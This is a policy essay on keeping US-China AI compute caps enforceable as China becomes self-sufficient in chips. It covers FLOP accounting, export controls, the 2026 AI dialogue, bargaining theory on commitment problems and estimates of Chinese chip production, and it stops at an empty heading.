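# Keeping AI compute limits in force after a rival can make its own chips

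## What compute limits are, and what chip supply does for them

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the computing power, or compute, that states or the companies within them may devote to artificial intelligence. Developers use compute both to train AI systems and to run them. Researchers have proposed such limits because the most capable systems have so far needed very large amounts of compute. Compute also depends on hardware that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power, so outsiders have a better chance of counting it than of tracking algorithms or data.

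Most proposals concern the United States and China. The United States and its allies control most of the world's advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China has bought from them for years and is building its own chip industry. The supplier state, alone or with allies, can promise chips to a rival that stays within agreed limits and stop deliveries if the rival exceeds them. This power is called supply leverage. It shrinks as the rival approaches self-sufficiency, the point at which the rival can make enough adequate AI chips that a cutoff no longer deters it. Both governments can anticipate that point while they negotiate.

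### Measuring compute

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI systems perform, chiefly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. Engineers count that work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The total measures the size of a training run, the long computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model performs well. For the usual kind of language model, a rule of thumb gives the total from the size of the model and the amount of training text, which developers count in word fragments called tokens:

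training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count in this calculation.

The hardware gives a second route to the same figure:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. A hundred thousand of them, running at 40% of peak for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An inspector who knows which chips a developer used, how many, and for how long can therefore check the amount of compute the developer reports for its model.

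Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. Ten thousand chips that each run at half the speed of an H100 count as 5,000. The unit is somewhat crude because it ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as one, but its memory is larger and faster, which often matters more when a company is running a finished model for its users. Two states with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore differ a good deal in what they can do with their chips.

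### What an agreement can cap

A compute cap can apply to training runs, to chip stocks or to chip production.

A cap on training runs sets a maximum number of FLOP for any one model. Of the possible compute limits, it most directly targets what worries its advocates, the development of more dangerous systems. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but crossing it triggers extra duties for the developer, not a prohibition. A training cap is hard to enforce because a run leaves few traces outside the data center, and a developer can split the work into stages and dispute which ones count. Better algorithms also produce more capable models from the same number of FLOP.

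A cap on chip stocks limits how many H100-equivalents a state, or everyone inside it, may hold. Chips are easier to find than computations, but the cap only loosely limits training, because a modest stock can run for a long time. At 40% of peak performance, 100,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days and about 1.3 × 10^27 in a year.

Production caps limit how many chips factories can make each year. Advanced chip factories are few, large and hard to hide. But a cap doesn't cover existing chips, and it also limits processors for phones and cars unless it treats AI chips separately.

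Simple bookkeeping connects stocks to production:

next year's stock = this year's stock − chips retired + home production + imports − exports

A rival that makes no chips can add compute only by importing them, legally or through smuggling, so a supplier that controls those imports can in effect set the rival's cap by itself. Once the rival makes its own chips, the supplier can no longer do this, and the agreement has to restrain production that the supplier does not own. Researchers have drafted agreements that attempt this, with caps that bind both sides.

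### The supply chain and export controls

Making an AI chip takes several specialized industries, and a few companies dominate each of them. Nvidia and its competitors design the processors. Foundries, factories that manufacture to other companies' designs, build the circuits on silicon wafers, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Foundries print the circuit patterns with light, a process called lithography. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's supply. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. A shortage at any of these stages holds up the finished product.

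An export control is a law that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers. The government can refuse the licence or grant it, with or without conditions. The United States also applies its rules to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so they reach factories in Taiwan and elsewhere. Controlling shipments does not automatically stop use, because a company can rent chips in another country. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced new restrictions covering overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

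The United States and China have both used export controls to bargain with each other. China depends on the United States and its allies for chips, while they depend on China for materials. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Washington recently eased some controls on AI chips, including the H200, and Beijing suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026.

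### Reward, punishment and information

Chip supply can do three jobs for an agreement. They are easy to run together, because the same shipments perform all of them.

Offering chips as a reward gives the rival a reason to join the agreement. The offer is worth the difference between the chips the rival would get under the agreement and those it could get without one. That difference is large when the rival's home-made chips are scarce and poor, and it narrows as they improve, though a rival that can make adequate chips may still want better or cheaper ones from abroad.

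Politics can make chip supply a weaker reward before a rival's engineering does. After the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for it "as they try to build out their own chip stack". In the same remarks, reported by AsiaOne, he judged China to be "probably many years behind". If he is right on both points, a government can turn down better foreign chips well before it can match them, because it wants its own manufacturers to have the customers. Bessent speaks for the supplier, and orders could be low for other reasons, such as price or licence terms. Even so, anyone designing compute limits cannot assume that a rival will want foreign chips just because it cannot yet make equally good ones.

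Cutting off supply as a punishment stops future deliveries but leaves the chips already in the rival's data centers running. Suppose a rival holds a million H100-equivalents and retires a tenth of them each year. A year after a complete cutoff, it still has 900,000. The lost growth hurts the rival if the supplier's own stock is doubling in the meantime, but it does not halt a training run already under way. Home production of 100,000 a year would keep the rival's stock level. A supplier that delivers the whole reward at the start also has nothing left to withhold.

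Third, supplying chips to a rival gives the supplier information about the rival's compute. When nearly all of a country's AI chips come from a few foreign sellers, their sales records show roughly how many it has, and a licence can require the buyer to disclose where the chips are and who uses them. Smuggling and resale make this information less accurate, but it remains useful. Domestic production is a bigger problem because the sales records then give only a minimum. If foreign companies have sold a rival a million H100-equivalents, and its own factories have made somewhere between 200,000 and 600,000, the total is between 1.2 and 1.6 million. The supplier could not tell from its records whether the rival was complying with a cap of 1.3 million.

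Self-sufficiency weakens the information, the threat of punishment and the reward that chip supply provides, but at different speeds. The information starts to become incomplete with the first batch of chips that no foreign seller has recorded, possibly years before the rival can do without imports. The threat can last longer and then fail rather quickly, once home output covers what the rival thinks it needs. It may last longer still if the rival's factories depend on a foreign machine or material that they cannot yet replace. The reward depends on how much better or cheaper foreign chips are than the rival's own, and on whether the rival is willing to buy them. A single date for "the end of chip leverage" would hide these differences. A replacement for one function may also not replace the others. Inspectors in data centers can restore the count of chips, for instance, but they give the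 rival no reason to join and do not penalize it for cheating.

### Where the talks stood in December 2026

The US and Chinese governments talk about AI, but they have not brought compute into those talks. Their previous official dialogue on AI was in May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

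The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Stanciuc describes as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. This exclusion may matter greatly for a compute agreement, because the US can't trade chips for limits without negotiating over those controls.

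During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two countries agreed to the incident channel and to a continuing dialogue, with the next meeting due by November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs in the summit, though some analysts it quoted thought the working-level contacts were worth having.

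Expectations for the November dialogue were similarly modest. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to people close to the talks and set out three likely directions in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would look for common grades of AI risk, settle the rules for reporting incidents (what to report, how fast, and what follows if a side fails to), and place AI governance in a wider framework with more countries. Compute limits were not on the list. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The arrangement carried no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump had said in September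 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the longer version of the Straits Times story carried by ChinaTechNews.com (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the main AI result was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part. AsiaOne's report of the interview mentions no separate session of the AI dialogue, and on 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should take up next, still described the meeting as due that month. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would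 work. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.

The United States and China have not agreed on a compute cap, and neither government has publicly offered one. Methods for keeping such a cap in force are therefore still proposals, and evidence about them has to come from bargaining theory, earlier controls on other technologies, and what engineers know about chips.

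Whoever drafts the agreement has to assume that the rival will one day make its own chips, and that both sides know this when they sign. Once it does, each state must still find the limits worth keeping and be able to see whether the other is keeping them. While the rival still wants the supplier's chips, the supplier has to obtain whatever makes this possible.

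## Why a promise made under dependence may not outlast it

A rival that accepts a compute cap in exchange for foreign chips may also promise, perhaps sincerely, to keep to the cap once it can make its own. But no court can force a state to keep such a promise, so the supplier state has to judge whether keeping it will still be in the rival's interest by then. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party will later have both the power and the reason to break its word. They developed the theory to explain wars, but much of it applies to any bargain between parties whose relative strength is changing.

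### Bargaining while power shifts

War is costly, so two states that can roughly foresee how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) gave two reasons why rational leaders may still fail to settle. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Or they may know everything relevant about each other but still be unable to trust each other to uphold the deal.

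Fearon argued that this inability to commit explains preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can. Before the First World War, Austria and Germany feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, it would have had good reason to pursue a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to accept it. He thinks this logic made Berlin more willing to risk war, but didn't cause the war on its own.

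In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears a later attack. Both sides understand each other perfectly, and the distrust comes from their situation. A supplier state can likewise distrust a rival without believing that it plans to cheat. It only has to expect that the rival, once self-sufficient, will ask for a higher cap and be harder to refuse. Friendlier leaders and warmer assurances would not change this.

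Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found this mechanism in models of party politics as well as coups and civil wars. In a model by Rui de Figueiredo, a party that seldom wins office is in power and must decide whether to trust its opponents not to repeal its policies. It will rarely be in office to retaliate if they do, so it uses inefficient procedures to lock the policies in while it can. Powell reports that de Figueiredo found support for this prediction in the timing of US states' adoption of the line-item veto. A supplier that expects to lose its leverage over chips is in a similar position, because it is losing its opportunity to punish a broken promise.

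### When the bargain becomes impossible

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell worked out how large the shift in power must be to make a bargain fail. In his model, two parties divide a benefit that arrives every period, but they cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use some form of power to secure a share permanently, though this destroys part of the benefit. The share each can secure changes over time.

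The benefit of a compute agreement is whatever the two states gain by keeping AI development within limits, including the money they save and the danger they avoid by not racing. The supplier uses its power by refusing the deal, withholding chips and racing ahead while the rival is short of them. A state's outside option is what it can secure without an agreement.

Let V be the yearly benefit and δ the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps if it arrives a year later. The whole stream of benefits, B, is then worth

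B = V + δV + δ²V + ... = V / (1 − δ)

Let S be the supplier's outside option today and R the rival's outside option next year. To keep the supplier from walking away, the rival must offer it at least S. The most the rival can hand over this year is all of V. From next year on, it can get R by itself, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less. It can credibly give up B − R from then on, which is worth δ(B − R) today. So

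largest credible offer = V + δ(B − R)

If S is larger than this, no efficient bargain is possible. Because V + δB equals B, the condition for failure simplifies to

S + δR > B

The deal fails when the value the supplier could get without it now, plus the discounted value the rival could get without it later, exceeds the total value at stake.

Suppose the benefit is 10 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so the total value at stake is 100. The supplier can secure 60 by refusing a deal, and the rival could secure 30 today. Those add up to 90, so an agreement saves 10, and a lasting split of 65 to 35 would leave both better off than no deal. But if the rival can secure 50 next year, it can credibly give up only the other 50 from then on. Its best offer today is 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, which is less than 60, so the supplier refuses and the two sides lose the 10 they could have saved. If the rival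 can secure only 40 next year, its best offer is 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64, and the deal holds. The deal fails if the rival can secure more than a little over 44 next year.

Powell also states the condition by comparing the shift in power with the surplus, the amount the parties save by agreeing. The surplus in the example is 10. When the rival's outside option rises from 30 to 50, the shift is 0.9 × 50 − 30 = 15, which is too large because it exceeds the surplus. When the option rises only to 40, the shift is 6, which is within the surplus.

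### Slow shifts and piecemeal concessions

Chip industries grow over many years, so a supplier might hope that no single year's change will be large enough to matter. But Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist. The invented example shows why if the rival's outside option rises by 10 a year, from 30 today to 40 next year and 50 the year after. The deal passes the one-year test, but over two years the rival can hand over at most 10 now, another 10 next year (worth 9 today) and 50 from the year after (worth 40.5 today). The total is 59.5, just short of the 60 that the supplier can get by refusing.

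Krainin also found that a shift in power may lead to war only after some delay. If the same holds for compute agreements, a few years of compliance are weak evidence that an agreement will last.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), however, argue in *The Armed Peace* that large, rapid shifts in power are not sufficient for war, because the size of the shift depends partly on the strategies the two sides choose. They also note that if the parties can adjust their bargain as power moves, the rising state can extract a series of small concessions without a war. A compute agreement could work this way, with the rival's cap rising a little each year. This is compatible with Krainin's result, since the supplier will keep conceding only while it expects to lose less from all its concessions together than from refusing. Both governments would therefore need to consider the whole series of concessions,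 not just the next one.

The historical evidence is inconclusive. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that statistical tests are difficult because they need a measure of what leaders expected, which can differ from observed power. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, but he also cites Jack Levy's argument that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war. The theory is more useful for identifying a danger than for predicting how often it will wreck an agreement.

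### The supplier cannot promise to keep supplying

The rival also faces a commitment problem. It would give up or slow its chip industry only if it expected foreign supply to continue, and the supplier cannot guarantee that.

The recent record of keeping chip limits in force is discouraging. The United States halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and reversed the policy three months later, assuring Nvidia it could resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to fit US export limits (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Washington later approved sales of the stronger H200. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

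By August, Beijing was letting some H200s in under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US was thought to allow each Chinese buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. He judges that the chips came too late for Nvidia because Chinese manufacturers had already taken the market.

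On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia had US approval to sell them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the halt raised doubts about the licensing agreement that the two governments had negotiated. Bessent's remark that Chinese buyers had placed few orders came three days after Kress's statement, so weak Chinese demand may only partly explain the low sales.

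Officials within the US government also disagreed. Kessler had pushed his staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to reporting by The Information summarized in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Chinese planner deciding whether to rely on American chips has to consider the president, the agencies, the next administration and Nvidia's board. A treaty might bind some of them more firmly than export licences did, but it would not by itself oblige a private company to sell.

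Even moderate doubts about supply can make home production worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival that imports its chips gains 10 a year if supply continues and 2 if it stops. If it builds its own factories, it gains 7 either way, after paying for them. Importing is then the better choice only if the rival thinks the chance of continued supply is more than 62.5%.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model this reaction for economic pressure in general. Countries that fear pressure from a dominant power adopt policies to insulate themselves, and the dominant power can gain by committing to limit coercion, because this keeps others in its network. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that such power grows disproportionately as a country approaches control of the whole supply of an input. They conclude that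 dependent countries could get much of the security they want by diversifying the sources of a few key inputs. Their leading application is finance, so the result may not transfer exactly to chips. If it does, a supplier of AI chips could lose much of its leverage well before the rival meets all its own needs.

The rival's doubts and the supplier's doubts reinforce each other. Each new factory increases R, so the rival can credibly offer less. This gives the supplier more reason to withhold chips while that still hurts the rival. Because the rival expects this, it has more reason to build factories.

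Dependence can lead a country into war, a worse outcome than an expensive factory program. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* (Bonfatti and O'Rourke, 2014) adapts Powell's model to explain why Japan attacked the West in 1941 and not the other way round. In this version, a catching-up country needs raw materials that the leading country can cut off. If its dependence grows over time, the catching-up country can become militarily weaker even while its economy grows faster, and it may strike first. China's dependence on foreign chips should fall as its own industry develops, which makes this outcome less likely. But that dependence could still rise for a while if Chinese demand for compute grew faster than Chinese production.

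The supplier's threats can also lack credibility. In Fearon's model, the declining state would not need to attack early if it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in to the stronger state's demands. Similarly, a supplier that could guarantee a severe response to any future breach would have less reason to refuse a deal now. But the rival knows that, when the time comes, the supplier may well prefer accepting a somewhat higher cap to carrying out its threat.

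### Why the rival might limit its own strength

If both sides foresee that a shift in power will ruin a bargain they want, the rising state could give up some of its future power. Fearon mentions this possibility, and Chadefaux (2011) models it in *Bargaining over power*. Two states bargain over a territory in two successive periods. When they can bargain only over territory, a large enough shift in power leads to war. War never occurs in equilibrium if they can also bargain over the resources that determine who would win, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. If bargaining fails in practice, he concludes, something must have made it impossible or too costly to negotiate over power itself.

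Such negotiations have precedents. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy that would overtake Britain's. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, France, Germany and other European states placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority that could monitor members and fine them. Chadefaux points out that Germany could still grow economically, and that monitoring would have given early warning of a military buildup.

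By this reasoning, whether a compute agreement can survive depends partly on what it caps. If it caps only training runs, the rival can keep expanding its chip factories while it complies, so it would be in a steadily better position if it left the agreement. A cap on chip production restrains this source of future power.

Chadefaux also examined what can prevent states from bargaining over power, and several of the obstacles apply to chips. One is that a state cannot hand back know-how, such as its engineers' knowledge of how to run an advanced manufacturing process. He considers this less serious than it looks, since knowledge usually has little effect without material resources. Chip engineers cannot make many chips without suitable machines. Thresholds are a bigger problem, because a state cannot offer a finely measured concession when its power changes in a jump, as in Chadefaux's example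 of a first nuclear weapon. A rival's first adequate substitute for a machine it could not buy abroad might be a similar jump.

Some sources of power are also sources of wealth. Chadefaux suggests that China might not be willing to reduce its economic growth just to reassure its neighbors, and it could object to a limit on its whole chip industry for the same reason. A limit on AI chips alone would slow growth less, if inspectors could tell them apart from other chips. Bargaining can also fail when the rising state values the future less than the declining one does, because the rising state will then concede too little now. Third parties and domestic politics can add further obstacles. For example, a government may find it hard to restrain chipmakers it has spent years subsidizing.

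Other research examines whether the supplier can stop the shift in advance. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarizes an argument by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that the most dangerous shifts in power nearly always result from a decision to build something, such as a nuclear arsenal, and take years to complete. If the stronger state can fully observe the investment, it can act before the investment pays off. The weaker state knows this and does not begin. War therefore requires uncertainty about what the other side is building.

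Chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide, but seeing them go up helps a supplier only if it has a response that outweighs what the rival gains by building them. China has been expanding its chip industry in full view, and US export controls have not deterred it. Withholding chips from a country that is building factories because it expects to lose access to chips may strengthen its resolve. Outsiders can also see a factory more easily than they can learn how many good chips it produces.

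### What does not carry over from war to chips

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. But a compute agreement can fail without any fighting, and in that case several assumptions of the war models fit poorly.

The most important assumption in Powell's model is that a state that fights secures its expected share for good. This is questionable even for wars. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 that ended short of total military victory, and they object that the theory does not explain how such wars resolve the commitment problem that supposedly caused them. The assumption is even more doubtful for chips, because after a cutoff the rival still has its engineers and factories, and has a stronger motive to replace imports.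 A cutoff gives the supplier time, perhaps enough to matter if AI progress is very fast, but it does not remove the rival's growing ability to make chips. The supplier's outside option of a cutoff may therefore be worth much less than the war models would suggest, which makes a bargain easier to reach.

Neither government knows when the rival will become self-sufficient or how much a lead in compute will be worth by then, though the models also assume that both do. Fearon's other explanation, private information, matters here too. A rival has reason to exaggerate its progress so that a cutoff looks pointless, and to understate it so that the supplier does not tighten controls on machines. Its own statements are therefore poor evidence of its progress.

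Powell's parties compete over a benefit that one side gains at the other's expense. Limits on AI may only partly fit this description, because both states could suffer from an accident or from systems neither can control. If the rival values the limits for this reason, becoming self-sufficient does not automatically give it a motive to abandon them. The theory shows that a promise backed only by chips is unreliable, but not whether the rival has other reasons to keep it.

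### What could repair the bargain

In the version of the invented example where the bargain fails, the supplier could secure 60 today and the rival could secure 50 next year. Several changes could make a bargain possible again by lowering the sum S + δR to 100 or below.

A costlier race would lower both outside options. If racing became worse by 3 for each side, the sum would be 57 + 0.9 × 47 = 99.3, and a deal could hold. Powell gives a simple rule for two very patient states. If a contest destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ, the bargain fails when

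Δ(1 − d) > d

With a rise of 20 percentage points, the bargain survives only if the contest would destroy at least a sixth of the prize. Much of the expected loss from an AI race would come from its danger, so the bargain depends heavily on whether leaders believe in that danger. Trump is reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead, which suggests he thinks the United States would do rather well without a deal.

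Making promises harder to reverse would also help. If the rival lost 6 by breaking the agreement, it could secure only 44 that way, and the deal would again just hold. The loss has to come from something the rival cannot easily undo once it is stronger. A penalty that consists only of withheld chips would not work, because the rival could by then make its own.

The supplier's promises need the same treatment, and institutions may help. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes the multilateral institutions that the United States built after the Second World War as commitment devices. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, likewise find that war is more likely when institutions constrain the stronger state less. For chips, an equivalent might be a supply commitment that no agency or president could cancel alone. The supplier would have to give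 up some freedom to use its leverage, and it may be difficult to win domestic support for this while the leverage is strong.

The remaining option is to reduce the shift in power. The rival could accept limits on its chip production, as in Chadefaux's model, or it could still need some foreign input after it learns to make AI chips. In the example, the rival's outside option next year would have to be 44 instead of 50. A real agreement requires an estimate of the rival's future outside option, which depends on how soon it can make enough adequate chips to withstand a cutoff.

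## Estimating when chip supply stops being leverage

A supply cutoff deters a rival only if the rival would lose more from the cutoff than it would gain by breaking the agreement. The supplier can estimate that loss from three numbers, all in H100-equivalents: the rival's current stock of chips (K), the chips it plans to add in the coming year (A), and the part of those additions that depends on foreign supply (F).

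share of additions lost = F / A

share of year-end stock lost = F / (K + A)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival holds 3 million H100-equivalents and plans to add 2 million over a year. If 1.2 million of the new ones depend on foreign supply, a cutoff would remove 60% of the additions and 24% of the 5 million the rival would have held at the end of the year. If only 0.3 million do, the cutoff would remove 15% of the additions and 6% of the year-end stock.

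F includes finished chips from abroad and chips that the rival makes at home using any foreign machine, material or component it could not replace within the year. Sales figures for finished chips therefore give only a minimum for F.

National totals can also obscure which uses of chips a cutoff would hurt most. If the rival trains models on only 0.5 million of its new chips, and all 0.3 million foreign ones are among them, the cutoff removes 60% of the chips it planned to add for training. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the American ones, which it could do while far behind in total.

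### Why leverage can end while the rival still imports chips

Suppose the agreement allows the rival 2 million new H100-equivalents, and its factories could make another 0.5 million if it ignored the cap. By breaking the agreement, the rival would gain 0.5 million and lose F. If F is 1.2 million, it ends the year with 0.7 million fewer than if it had complied, and if F is 0.3 million, it ends with 0.2 million more. The threat stops working once F falls below 0.5 million, at which point a quarter of the rival's permitted additions still depend on foreign supply.

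Chip supply stops being leverage sooner if the rival doubts that the supplier would carry out its threat. If the rival sees only an even chance of that, F has to be at least 1 million to deter it. The leverage could last longer if a cutoff would run for several years, because the losses build up, or if the rival values a foreign chip more highly than its arithmetic speed suggests.

### How many chips China makes

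Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports these figures from the market researcher IDC. Huawei and four smaller Chinese makers together had 47% of the market, and Nvidia had 34%. Nvidia's share was 90% or more before 2023, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), which the Brookings Institution researcher gave to a US House committee.

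IDC's figures imply a market of about 2 million chips in the half-year. If foreign companies had delivered none, China would have lost 34% to 53% of those chips, depending on how many of the remaining sellers were foreign.

Production plans are a poor guide to output. Chan reported in April that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips this year and that Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators. But Cambricon's 5% share in IDC's figures is only about 100,000 accelerators in six months. Zhang also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will grow 83% in 2026, to 5 million. The Chinese makers that IDC named shipped fewer than a million in the first half, so TrendForce is probably including foreign chips or counting differently.

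Chan considers factory capacity the main bottleneck. Chinese foundries cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so companies such as SMIC, the largest, print fine patterns in several passes with older ones. This severely reduces the yield, the share of processors on a wafer that work. He does not put a percentage on it, and CSIS expects China to keep its yields secret. The uncertainty matters because

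working processors = wafers × processors per wafer × yield

If each wafer held 60 processors (an invented figure), 50,000 wafers would give 0.9 million working processors at a 30% yield and 1.8 million at 60%. An outsider who could count every wafer but didn't know the yield might still misjudge the number of working processors by a factor of two. According to Chan, SMIC and other foundries want to raise their output of advanced wafers fivefold within one to two years.

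For now, output falls well short of demand. Huawei's rotating chairman Xu Zhijun admitted in September that the company could hardly satisfy even its Chinese customers, according to Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Huawei also raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing scarce components (The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026)). In early December Yan Junjie, the founder of the AI developer MiniMax, called the compute shortage the biggest constraint on its M4 model, which he rated 50 out of 100. 정 (2026), in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, also reports that MiniMax had redesigned its whole system to use less compute.

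### Quality, cost and software

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The Ascend 970 should follow in 2028, and Huawei says each generation will have twice the computing power of the last. Peddie notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) that the training version of the 960 is three quarters ahead of schedule. Chan still expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's newest ones in speed and memory for the foreseeable future.

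Huawei tries to make up the difference by connecting many chips into one system, which it calls a supernode. This uses more electricity for the same work. Huawei had planned to put 15,488 chips in an Ascend 960 supernode but now plans 4,096. Experts quoted by 三立新聞網 blame the cut on limited production and scarce memory.

Higher costs may not delay self-sufficiency much, because a government can subsidize chips it considers essential. But the same budget will buy fewer chips.

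Software is now a weaker reason to doubt that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's, particularly for training. In June the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, China's biggest model trained on local chips, according to *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026). Meituan trained it for over a month on about 50,000 chips, which *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (数智前线, 2026) identifies as Huawei's Ascend.

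LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on an average token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 10^25 FLOP. The cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day once it was running steadily, according to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026). At a trillion a day, its useful output equals that of roughly 8,300 H100s running at 40% of peak, so each Chinese chip did about a sixth of the work of an H100. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the rule of thumb leaves out some of the work of processing long texts. LongCat-2.0 shows that Chinese chips can train a large model, but not that they can match the largest foreign runs. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s would perform about 35 times as many operations as LongCat-2.0's training took.

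The run also took years of preparation. 数智前线 reports that Meituan's engineers started working with Chinese chips in 2023 and had to write basic routines that come ready-made in Nvidia's software. Another Chinese company, iFlytek, began training models on Ascend chips that year, an effort that involved more than a thousand engineers at its peak.

Later developers may need less effort. China Telecom's Xing 4.1 Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model released in early December, was trained on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. 정 also describes FlagOS, software from a Beijing institute that lets developers run one model on 35 kinds of chip from 21 manufacturers. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of a DeepSeek model using two different sets of Ascend software. But DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia chips, according to media reports cited by 数智前线, and adapted it to Ascend for use after training.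 It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. For now, Chinese chips are much closer to adequate for running finished models than for training the best ones.

### How much compute China has in total

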